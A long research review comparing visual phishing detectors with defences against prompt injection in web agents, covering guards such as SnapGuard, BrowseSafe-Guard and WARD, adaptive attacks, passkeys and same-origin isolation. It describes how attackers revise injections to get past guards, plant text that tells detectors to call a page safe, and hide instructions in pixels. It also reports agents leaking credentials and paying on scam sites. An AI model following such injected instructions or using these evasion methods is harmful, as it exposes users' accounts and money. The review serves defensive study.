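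Suppose three pixels in ten lie on sharp edges with a gradient length of 200 and the other seven have a length of zero. The average length is 60 and the average square is 12,000, so φ = 12,000 − 60² = 8,400. If a plain pop-up covers most of the page and leaves only one sharp pixel in ten, the average length is 20 and the average square is 4,000, so φ falls to 3,600.

SnapGuard treats a low score as suspicious because its designers observed that injected content tends to make a page smoother. Two harmless examples in the paper score about 17,000, and two malicious ones score 457 and 2,672. The designers chose the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless images would fall below it.

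For the text test, SnapGuard runs text recognition on the screenshot and again on a copy with the nearly white areas inverted. Pale text that blends into a white background can become readable in the copy. SnapGuard then searches the combined text for requests to click, enter credentials, follow a link or ignore earlier instructions.

On images from WAInjectBench, SnapGuard had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. It took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o, and needed no graphics processor. On average, SnapGuard detected 66% of the attacks. It detected 53% of the WebInject screenshots, while GPT-4o detected none of them.

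Despite its slightly higher F1, SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, while GPT-4o flagged almost none. SnapGuard's average false alarm rate is lower, at 9%, only because it includes individual pictures taken from webpages, where the rate was 4%. False alarms had little effect on F1 because about 70% of the test images were malicious. If attacks are as rare as phishing pages are in normal browsing, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms would be false.

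The image test responds to plain areas, which also have no direct connection to injected instructions, and many legitimate pages are plain. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from this test. The browser agent's screenshots had uniform borders, which pushed most of the attacked pages below the threshold, and the attackers' sign-in and permission pages contained very little. SnapGuard raised no alarms on the harmless pages, but these came from only ten websites.

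The SnapGuard paper did not test the guard against an attacker who knew the method. It added random noise to the screenshots and tried other text-reading programs, and F1 held up well with most of them. Neither change resembles deliberate evasion. When Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method, the attack success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for the browser agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% for the screenshot-only agent.

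Li and Li report an even worse result for SnapGuard, a false alarm rate of 100%. This is weak evidence about the published system because their version used different measures of image variation, treated high values as suspicious instead of low ones, and left out the text test.

### The same attack in different page views

A guard can miss an injection in one page view and catch it in another. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o both on the injected text by itself and on screenshots of the page, with almost identical prompts:

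| Attack | Detected from text | Detected from screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 0.9% | 75.5% |
| WASP | 60.7% | 92.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 93.8% |
| EIA, with explicit instructions | 91.9% | 77.6% |

A short instruction to click something looks harmless on its own, but the screenshot shows it in a box that doesn't belong on the page. EIA has the opposite pattern because its added elements are designed to blend into the page's layout. The comparison somewhat favours screenshots because the text version left out the rest of the page.

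In BrowseSafe++, detection varied between views even though the whole page was available in each one. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, detected 73.7% of the attacks in its best text view. Counting an attack as detected if the model flagged it in any of the three text views raised this to 87.7%. The view mattered most for subtle attacks. In Markdown, the detection rate fell by 14 to 16 points for injections that try to change the agent's role or preferences, or that tempt it with supposed tools, but by only 4 points for those that openly tell the agent to ignore its instructions.

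Checking several views therefore finds more attacks, but the false alarms also add up. Chen and colleagues do not report the false alarm rate for the combined views. Liu and colleagues combined five image detectors and accepted an alarm from any of them. The average detection rate rose from 38% for GPT-4o alone to 50%, but the false alarm rate on screenshots rose from 0.3% to 16.8%. Requiring a majority of detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms but reduced the detection rate to about 1%.

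A guard that reads only HTML is also a poor match for an agent that works from screenshots. It can flag hidden text that the agent would never see, and it is unlikely to detect a perturbed image.

### Models that flag an injection and follow it anyway

Chen and colleagues tested whether a general model's ability to recognise injected instructions makes a separate guard unnecessary. They gave fifteen models the same attacked pages in two tests. In one, the model classified the page. In the other, it worked as an agent with access to a user's accounts and tools, and was told to finish the task without pausing for confirmation.

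The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these, or 74.15%, the same model had flagged the page in the classification test. The share of pages on which a model did both was 19.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but only 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

This is good evidence that recognising an injection when asked is different from resisting it during a task. But the percentages probably overstate the danger, because partial compliance counted as following the injection, such as adding an odd message to the end of the answer when the injection asked for one. When the researchers later required the attacker's whole goal to succeed, the original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks for any of the seven agents tested.

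The result supports using a guard that only classifies pages, but it does not show that such a guard would have stopped 74% of these cases in practice, because the models that flagged the injections also flagged many harmless pages.

### What false alarms cost over a whole task

A false alarm rate per page can look low and still be a serious problem for an agent. If a guard wrongly flags a share f of harmless pages and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n pages is

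1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For BrowseSafe-Guard on screenshots, f is 0.0608. Over 20 pages, the probability is 1 − 0.9392²⁰, or about 71%. The same calculation gives these results for other guards:

| Guard | False alarms per page or step | Chance of an interruption in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 14.3% | 95% |
| SnapGuard, screenshots | 14% | 95% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion parameters | 13.1% | 94% |
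| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshots | 6.08% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 4.0% | 56% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 1.35% | 24% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 0.25% | 5% |

The rates come from different sets of pages, so the table is not a ranking. To interrupt no more than 5% of 20-page tasks, a guard can flag at most about one harmless page in 390.

In reality the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a guard that wrongly flags one page of a website will probably flag the next one too. The false alarms would then be concentrated in fewer tasks. In the extreme case, BrowseSafe-Guard would flag every page in 6% of tasks and none in the others. The true share of interrupted tasks is probably between 6% and 71%, with some websites almost unusable. BrowseSafe-Guard's 6% also comes from screenshots of full pages, while many agents see one screenful at a time and would need several checks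 per page.

The effect of an interruption depends on what happens next. Tasks in the trial by Cao and colleagues averaged about nine steps, so WebAgentGuard's rate of 13.1% would interrupt roughly three-quarters of them if errors were independent. Yet the reported loss in performance was only 7.9%. Clustered errors may explain part of the difference, and an alarm can cause the agent to fail only at tasks it would otherwise have completed.

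Chen and colleagues measured how BrowseSafe-Guard affected attacks and task completion on 1,024 tasks. The guard read each page as Markdown and replaced any page it flagged with a notice. On attacked pages, it reduced the success rate of the original injections from 4.00% to 1.37%, or from 41 tasks to 14. On clean pages, it reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%, a loss of 68 tasks.

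The guard prevented 27 attacks in a test where every page was malicious, and caused 68 tasks to fail in a test where every page was harmless. On the web, where most pages are harmless, it would cause many more failures for each attack it prevented. However, a stolen password can do far more damage than a failed task, and injections that attackers have revised succeed much more often than the original ones used in this test.

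## Attackers who adapt, and detectors that can be instructed

Most detection rates reported so far come from fixed attacks, which nobody revised after seeing how the guard responded. A real attacker can change a failed injection and try again. Guards built on language models also have a weakness that Phishpedia and its predecessors did not have, because an attacker can write instructions to the guard on the page it checks.

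### What a fixed test leaves out

In the agent test by Chen and colleagues, BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.53% of the pages with their original injections. Suppose an attacker tries several injections, each with the same independent 5.47% chance of getting past the guard. The probability that at least one of n gets past is

1 − 0.9453ⁿ

This is about 36% for 8 attempts and 97% for 64. The same calculation turned a small false alarm rate into frequent interruptions, but here it favours the attacker. It ignores that an injection also has to work on the agent, which makes the attack harder, and that the attacker learns from each failure, which makes it easier.

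One informed revision can make an attack much harder to detect. Liu and colleagues tested PromptArmor, which prompts GPT-4o to look for injections in text, on the injected comments and issue reports from the WASP attack. When they rewrote these by hand to remove the explicit commands but keep the purpose, the detection rate fell from 70% to 36%. Elsewhere the paper gives 61% for the original text, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large either way. They do not report how often the reworded text still hijacked an agent, and some of it may have become less effective as well as harder to detect.

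In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for the majority. Lee and colleagues had already found something similar in phishing research when they retrained logo detectors on perturbed logos, then evaded the improved detectors with new perturbations.

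### What an adaptive test has to specify

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers state what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as success. Published tests differ on all of these:

| Test | What the attacker knows | Attempts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Roughly what the detector looks for | 1 | The detector misses the text |
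| Cao and colleagues | The guard's verdicts and explanations | Up to 10 | The guard misses a valid injection |
| Zhang and colleagues | How the defence works and responds, but not the model's weights | Up to 10 | The agent takes a specified harmful step before any alarm |
| Chen and colleagues | How the agent responded | Up to 64 | The agent meets a goal fixed in advance |

The definition of a successful attack can change the measured result more than the defence does. When Zhang and colleagues tested an unprotected browser agent on older pop-ups that openly state a malicious task, it tried to follow the instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the attacker's task in 35.1%. Researchers who choose between such figures after seeing the results can make the same agent look highly vulnerable or fairly safe.

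The researchers counted an attack with their own pop-ups as a success only if the agent typed into a fake login form, granted a permission or requested a file before the defence raised an alarm. They checked this from logs instead of asking a language model to judge. They also ran each revised page three more times, so one lucky run during the search did not count as a success.

Revised pop-ups succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both the browser agent and the screenshot-only agent. Most of the defences had also failed to stop the original pop-ups, so this average is a poor measure of how much adaptation helped. Revision also made the pop-ups more persuasive to the agent. An image classifier had raised no alarms about the original pop-ups, yet the success rate against the browser agent it guarded still rose from 89.3% to 95.6% after revision.

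The results are more informative for defences that had worked at first. On the browser agent, the attack success rate against SnapGuard rose from about 16% to 81%, much too large an increase for persuasion alone to explain. Another defence, which shows the agent worked examples of refusing suspicious requests, had held the rate on the screenshot-only agent to 36.9%, but it rose to 69.8% after the attacks were revised. Against DeAction, which compares each proposed action with the user's task, the rate rose from 60.9% to 88.3% on the screenshot-only agent, but only from 70.4% to 74.1% on the browser agent.

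A determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest, because the revisions were made by a small model with 8 billion parameters in at most ten attempts. In a comparison by Nasr and colleagues on selected scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

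Limiting the number of attempts on the real target may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had defeated one agent and used them unchanged on agents that had the same defences but were built on two other models. The attacks succeeded 84% to 95% of the time on average. An attacker who can get a copy of the defence could therefore practise on another agent, much as someone trying to get past an ad blocker can practise on a downloaded copy.

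### Why WARD passed one test and failed another

Cao and colleagues trained their guard, WARD, partly on attacks that a language model had revised to get past it. During training, the attacker had five attempts per example. In the final test, attackers almost never succeeded within five attempts, but succeeded on 3% to 6% of examples within ten. In another test, with a different attacker and ordinary text tasks, about 3% of attacks succeeded against WARD, compared with 92% against PromptArmor.

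Yet WARD had barely reduced the success of the original pop-ups in the test by Zhang and colleagues, and revised ones defeated the browser agent 92.0% of the time even with the larger version of WARD. The two criteria differ, but that can't explain such a large gap. WARD had learned to detect malicious requests, and these pop-ups contain only ordinary ones. An adaptive test covers only the kinds of attack the researchers let the attacker try, so a good result in one test may not carry over to another.

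### Revised injections against agents

BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive test in BrowseSafe++, starts with injections from the benchmark and revises them after each failure. Chen and colleagues ran it on 1,024 tasks with seven agents. They fixed the attacker's goal for each task beforehand, then checked the agent's final answer, any changes to files or messages, or both. These are the success rates:

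| Agent's model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts | Goals that alter the answer | Goals that change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
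| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

No guard was involved, so the table measures how well the agents resist injections and not how well anything detects them.

How often an agent followed the original injections poorly predicted how well it would resist the revised ones. Sonnet 5 followed the originals more than three times as often as Kimi K2 did, but it was by far the most resistant agent after revision. Kimi K2 was defeated on 95% of tasks over 64 attempts, which repetition alone doesn't explain. If every attempt had succeeded with an independent probability of 0.59%, 64 attempts would have defeated it on about 32% of tasks.

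The two strongest agents did much better against attackers who wanted to change data than against those who only wanted a different answer. This matters because sending a message or altering a file usually does more damage than a strange sentence in a summary, although a false answer can mislead the user. The adaptive test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it doesn't show how those newer models would compare.

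### How much a guard helps

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page:

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Success within 64 attempts, goals that change data | 82.13% | 66.67% |
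| Average number of attempts | 9.73 | 16.98 |

The guard prevented about two-thirds of the successes on the first attempt, but only about a quarter within 8 attempts and a tenth within 64, so its benefit depends heavily on how long the attacker keeps trying. Revising an injection evidently helps more than trying unrelated ones, because the success rate within 8 attempts is well above the 36% calculated earlier, even though these attacks had to get past the guard and work on the agent.

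Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 were on pages the guard had passed. In the other 14, the attacker succeeded even though the guard had blocked the page, for example because the attacker aimed to disrupt the task. A user might not notice a successful attack either, because in 182 of the 194 cases where the attacker changed data, the agent also completed the user's task.

The guard still has some value because it nearly doubled the average number of attempts, and more attempts on a live service give its operator more chances to notice the attack. But it also made the agent fail at more harmless tasks, as described earlier. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with the classifier that reads screenshots.

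### Phishing pages that address the detector

A sentence on the page telling Phishpedia to report the site as safe would have no effect, because Phishpedia only compares logos. When a language model judges the page, as in part of PhishLLM, the same sentence could influence the verdict. The attacker doesn't need to calculate a perturbation or alter the logo, and a person may never notice the sentence.

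In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) measured this weakness in four models that judged a site from its address, HTML and screenshot. They built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands and added 25 messages in eight ways each, making 2,000 pages. Without the messages, every model identified the pages as phishing. The test was fairly hard for the attacker, because the models probably knew the brands' real domains and the fake domains were random letters.

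The researchers also added messages to 25 real phishing pages that all four models had classified correctly without a message, producing 225 altered versions. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with a basic prompt, a detailed prompt from earlier research, and InjectDefuser, the researchers' defence.

| Model | Built pages, basic | Built pages, detailed | Built pages, InjectDefuser | Real pages, basic | Real pages, detailed | Real pages, InjectDefuser |
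|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% | 52.0% | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% | 70.2% | 43.6% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 77.8% | 62.2% | 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% | 67.1% | 45.3% | 20.4% |

An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid phishing verdict. Some messages led the model to classify the page as legitimate, while others made it refuse to answer or return output that the detector's software could not process. In some of the latter cases, the model's explanation still listed signs of phishing. A missing verdict helps the attacker if the detector passes the page by default, but not if the detector treats it as an alarm. The success rates therefore overstate the threat to a detector that raises an alarm, though such a detector might also block harmless pages whenever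 the model failed to answer.

Messages in parts of the page that the browser does not display generally worked better than messages visible in the screenshot. A detector that reads only screenshots would not see the hidden ones. However, Koide and colleagues found that models with better vision were also better at reading faint messages in an image, so improving a model's vision may give attackers another way to instruct it.

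They also tested two tasks that PhishLLM and similar systems give to a language model: deciding whether a page asks for credentials and naming its brand. On 40 screenshots, the attacks succeeded 2.5% to 25% of the time, depending on the model and task. The sample is small, and the researchers did not attack the complete systems. Still, an error in either task could make such a system classify a phishing page as legitimate.

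### What InjectDefuser recovered and cost

InjectDefuser tells the model to treat all page content as untrusted evidence and marks where that content begins and ends. It looks up the legitimate domains of the brand the page appears to imitate and adds them to the prompt. It also checks that the model's answer has the required format, repairs small errors and treats larger ones as possible signs of manipulation. The lookup restores part of the benefit of a reference list, since the model no longer has to recall a brand's domains, but the list must again be kept complete and current.

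The defence lowered the attacks' success rate for every model, but it worked far better with GPT-5 than with the others. Nearly half of the attacks on real pages still succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5, the rate was close to zero on the built pages but 8.9% on the real ones. These two rates are not directly comparable because the real pages had a narrower selection of messages, but the near-zero rate probably underestimates the risk in actual use.

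Koide and colleagues measured false alarms on 250 legitimate, little-visited websites. Compared with the basic prompt, InjectDefuser slightly lowered the false alarm rate for GPT-5, from 1.6% to 1.2%, and for Grok 4 Fast, from 5.2% to 4.4%. It raised the rate for Llama 4 Maverick from 2.0% to 3.6%, and for Gemma 3 27B from 6.5% to 25.2%, so Gemma's improved resistance may come partly from calling more pages phishing regardless of their content.

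With GPT-5, each site took 14.7 seconds, including about 3 for the defence, which added less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. The total time is too long for a check that must finish before a page appears.

Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear case of a message aimed at a detector. The DeBank imitation described earlier came close, but its hidden text targeted agents.

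### Guards can be addressed too

A guard that uses a language model reads the same page as the agent, so an attacker can include one message for the agent and another for the guard. Cao and colleagues tested this by taking pages that already contained an attack and adding text aimed at the guard's verdict. The larger version of WebAgentGuard detected 85% of the attacks in their own test set without the added text, 23% with the text in the HTML, and 68% with the text only in the screenshot.

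The same difference appeared in the four other collections. Across all five, text in the HTML lowered the detection rate by 21 to 62 percentage points, compared with 5 to 18 points for text in the screenshot. This agrees with the phishing results and suggests that a guard limited to screenshots is harder, but not impossible, for attackers to instruct.

WARD had the same weakness before the researchers trained it on such messages. On one collection, the larger version detected only 17% of attacks when the added text was in both the HTML and the screenshot. After the training, it detected every attack in all five collections, even though the test messages were new to it. A legitimate page rarely has a reason to tell a guard what to decide, so a guard that recognises such a message has evidence of an attack.

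The test included only malicious pages, so it doesn't show how often WARD would flag harmless text written for AI systems, such as documentation for coding agents. Neither study let attackers revise these messages after seeing them fail, so InjectDefuser's 0.3% with GPT-5 applies only to fixed attacks. In BrowseSafe++, GPT-5.5's rate was also low for fixed attacks, at 0.49%, but revising the attacks raised it to 65%.

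## Where the comparison fails, and defences that do not rely on recognising the page

Phishpedia can ignore a page's text because it has PayPal's logo and a list of PayPal's domains, neither of which the attacker wrote. A guard that screens pages for injected instructions usually has no comparable reference, so it has to judge the page from content the attacker supplied. Some defences therefore restrict where a password works or what the agent can do, instead of trying to recognise the malicious page.

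### Nothing to compare the page with

An attacker can post a review on a real shopping site that contains an instruction for the agent. The domain is genuine, so the page passes the brand-domain check. The guard also has no clean original to compare the page with, because every new review changes it. It has to work out from the wording whether the review is meant to divert the agent, and the same request to open a link can be harmless for one user's task and harmful for another's.

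One reply is that a guard does have a reference, the user's request, which the attacker can't edit. Before the agent acts, the Supervisor module in *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the page's claims fit what the agent already knows, so an email about a Bank of America account from a misspelled domain fails. It also checks whether the action fits the user's goal, so a download fails if the user only asked to read product reviews.

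The researchers tested pages that used urgency, rewards or forged identities to make agents download files, grant permissions or disclose personal data. These pages succeeded 67.5% of the time on average against five agent frameworks running GPT-4o. Supervisor reduced the success rate by up to 78.1% on average and added 7.7% to the running time. However, some of the test requests ruled out what the attacker wanted, for example by asking the agent to browse reviews without disclosing personal data. Real users seldom state such limits, so the comparison would probably be harder in practice.

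A user's request is also much more open to interpretation than a list of domains. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. Agents that voiced a concern but went ahead usually cited the user's request as the reason, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often cited the same request as a reason not to accept the site's terms. On 105 tasks, agents running on different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions.

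A guard could also use who wrote each part of the page as a reference. Browsers treat everything that a third party's script writes into a page as the site's own content. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) adds a program that records which script created or changed each element. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's own records missed 58.7% of the elements that third parties had created or changed. An attacker can't alter the program's record by rewording the text, but a hostile script on the page could tamper with the current version.

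Third-party authorship is weaker evidence of an attack than a wrong domain. A PayPal login form on a domain that PayPal doesn't own is nearly always fraudulent, but third-party elements are often legitimate. They made up 22.7% of the elements on the average page and included cookie dialogs, video players and calendars. Iqbal also trusts everything that the site's own server delivers. On many sites this would include reviews and comments, so the authorship record would not single out the planted review in the example above. A screenshot doesn't show who supplied each element, so a guard that sees only pixels would have to get that information from the browser.

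### Nobody to convince

A phishing page has to fool a person, which limits how far an attacker can alter it. Yuan and colleagues found that people are more likely to recognise a phishing page when it has been visibly altered. An injected instruction, by contrast, only has to affect the model. It can sit off-screen or blend into the background, and even a plainly visible one may go unnoticed because the user may never look at the page.

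The attacker still has to influence the model, and if the agent works from screenshots, the instruction has to be in the pixels. A guard that reads the same screenshot therefore has a chance of finding it. In the tests described earlier, guards often found openly worded instructions but could miss pixel-level perturbations and pop-ups with an ordinary sign-in request.

Defenders can run a user study to estimate how many people a missing logo would put off. They have no equally good way to predict which changes would make an injection fail, since that depends on the model and can change with the next version. So the need to keep an attack effective probably limits injection writers less than it limits phishers.

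### Agents on ordinary phishing pages

The comparison holds best when an agent lands on an ordinary phishing page. The page imitates a brand on the wrong domain, just as it would for a person, and contains no injected instruction.

*Scamlexity* describes tests of this kind that the security company Guardio ran in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. The researchers also sent a fake Wells Fargo email with a link to a real phishing page that Google Safe Browsing had not flagged. Comet opened the link, treated the page as genuine and helped the user fill in the login form.

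Guardio gives no counts, so its tests show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Two independent studies from late 2026 measured rates and got very different results.

In ScamWorld, Wu and colleagues tested agents running on six models. Depending on the model, the agents took the harmful final step, such as making a payment, in 11% to 35% of tasks on scam sites. They were much more careful with secrets than with money, going ahead in 28% of scams that involved a payment but only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rate was 7% on sites the researchers classified as credential phishing.

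*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) found far more leaks. It gave agents synthetic account details for 15 fictional services. In each test, the user either supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, or asked it to sort an inbox that contained a phishing email. The agents saw each page's address, text and form fields, but no screenshot.

| Model | Leaked details, asked to log in | Legitimate logins not attempted | Leaked details, sorting an inbox | Legitimate logins not attempted |
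|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

A seventh model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaked details in 76.7% of cases when asked to log in.

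The agents did better than the last column suggests. Ahmed and colleagues counted a failure whenever an agent submitted no form on a legitimate site, but nobody had asked these agents to log in. A user who wanted a sorted inbox might be glad that the agent left the accounts alone.

Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. A model may know Wells Fargo's domain, but it can't know an invented bank's. The users in CredLeakBench also sent agents straight to the phishing page, while Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a warning sign before the final step. The true rate may be closer to the ScamWorld figure for famous brands and to the CredLeakBench figure for a small employer's login page.

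CredLeakBench also tested something close to the brand-domain check. When Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the official domain and told it to compare this with the page's address, leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and the share of legitimate logins it attempted rose by 23.4 percentage points. Five of the seven models improved on both measures. When the user only sounded cautious, GPT-5-mini's leaks fell by a similar amount, but the share of legitimate logins it attempted fell by 46.9 points.

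Many of the remaining leaks came from pages with the correct hostname but no encryption. Opus 4.8 leaked details on 90.6% of these pages and on 9.4% of pages with a misspelled domain. An attacker would have to intercept the connection to exploit the missing encryption, which ordinary phishers don't do. Without the unencrypted pages, Opus's overall leak rate would drop from 31% to about 23%.

Agents also seem able to recognise many scams that they fall for. When Wu and colleagues asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. Similarly, as noted earlier, models follow injections they can flag. A one-sentence warning in the user's request reduced deception by 24 points across three models and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by only 3 points. However, only 53 sites were legitimate,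 and some models wrongly called up to 9% of them scams when asked directly.

None of these studies used a visual phishing detector to screen pages for the agent. Such a detector might have caught the fake Walmart shop and the Wells Fargo page, but it would do little against a fraudulent shop or investment site that does not imitate an existing brand. Agents in ScamWorld fell for investment fraud 34% of the time, far more often than for credential phishing.

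An agent that refuses a phishing link can also leave a real bill unpaid. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether agents would ignore the link and log in through the genuine address, which was in the agents' records. The best model, GPT-5-mini, did so in 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in this test but never completed the login.

### Credentials that work on only one domain

A password manager stores each password with the domain it belongs to and offers to fill it in only on that domain. Passkeys and security keys provide stronger protection. When a user registers with a site, the device creates a pair of keys, gives the site the public key and keeps the private one. At login, the site sends a random challenge. The browser adds the domain it is connected to, and the device signs the result only if it holds a key for that domain.

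The device has no key for paypal-verify.example, so it signs nothing. Relaying a challenge from the real PayPal doesn't help the attacker, because the browser still reports the phishing site's domain.

Unlike Phishpedia, a passkey doesn't have to recognise the brand, so removing the logo, cloaking the page or delaying its images doesn't help the attacker. Passkeys also raise no false alarms about harmless pages, although losing the device can cause trouble for the user.

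The main evidence comes from human users rather than agents. In a 2019 study of attempts to hijack Google accounts, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. Google sells such keys and co-ran the study, but the result is what we would expect from how the keys work.

Nobody seems to have published a test of passkeys with web agents, but CredLeakBench suggests which attacks they would stop. Six of its eight kinds of phishing page use the wrong hostname, so a password manager would not fill in the password there and a passkey would not work. A password manager that compares only hostnames might still fill in a password on the unencrypted pages that fooled most models, but a passkey would not work on those pages because it requires a secure connection.

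This protection disappears if the agent has the password itself, because it can then type it anywhere. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes a partial solution in Browser Use, an open-source agent framework. The model receives only a placeholder, which the surrounding program replaces with the real password when the agent types. The model can't reveal a password it has never received, but it still controls where the password is entered, so a domain check is still necessary. Mudryi and colleagues found a way around Browser Use's check.

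An agent may also read a password after a password manager has filled it in correctly. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that two AI browsing products could read passwords that the page displayed only as dots. A passkey avoids this problem because its private key never appears on the page.

Even a passkey protects only the login. It would not have stopped Comet from giving card details to the fake shop, since a card number works on any site. In ScamWorld, agents were already cautious about credentials but much less cautious about payments, which passkeys do not protect. Once the user has logged in to the real site, an injected instruction there can also make the agent misuse the account without the password.

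### One agent on many websites

Browsers limit this kind of misuse with the same-origin policy, which prevents a page from reading or changing content from another origin, roughly another website. A malicious site open in one tab can't read the bank page open in another. An agent can undermine this policy because it may read both pages and type what it learned from one into the other. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the general problem as data moving without adequate controls between websites, the agent's conversation, the model provider's servers and the wider internet.

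Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven products in January and February 2026. They used simple test pages to find out what each agent could read and do:

| Product | Reads embedded frames from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
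| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, standard mode | No | Only after switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can both read other sites' frames and type into pages. Every agent that could read the frames could also type. The researchers made ChatGPT Atlas's Agent Mode copy content from an embedded frame into a form on the surrounding page, and also from the page into the frame, as a malicious advertisement might. The other three products with both abilities did not follow the injected instructions, but the instructions were simple and the researchers were not trying to find the best possible attack. The products may also have changed since then.

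Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet therefore had some protection, but it depended on the model resisting the injection, whereas the same-origin policy works without anyone's judgement. The alternative is to give the agent fewer abilities. Firefox AI Mode, the least risky product in the study, was also the most limited, according to the University of Washington's account.

The policy can fail even without an attacker, because agents often move data between origins during harmless use, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They built SOPGuard, which enforces the policy inside an open-source agentic browser, and report that it works with little delay or loss of usefulness. A strict version would interfere with many tasks that users may want done, such as copying an address from an email into a shop's order form.

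### Limits that code enforces

Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, argues that even a 1% vulnerability rate is unacceptable when an agent has access to someone's bank, email and work accounts. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes such an agent, therefore wants limits set by ordinary code rather than by a model's judgement. An injection may still manipulate the agent, but the program around it blocks the harmful action.

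CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the user's instructions separate from outside data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a document to the address in Bob's latest email. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the document. A second model extracts the address from the email, but it can't use any tools. The system records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a set of rules before sending anything.

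An instruction hidden in Bob's email therefore can't add a step to the program. It might make the second model return the wrong address, but a rule can block the message if the address came from an untrusted source. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

That loss is modest, but AgentDojo gives agents software tools with known functions. A web agent often can't plan its clicks until it has seen which buttons the page offers. If the planning model reads the page to find out, the attacker's text can reach it again.

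Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one page element at a time. The model receives the user's request, the current element and a log of earlier operations, but not the text of any other element. It decides whether to click, type or select something there. The surrounding program then carries out that action only if the element allows it, and asks the user first if a third party created or changed the element.

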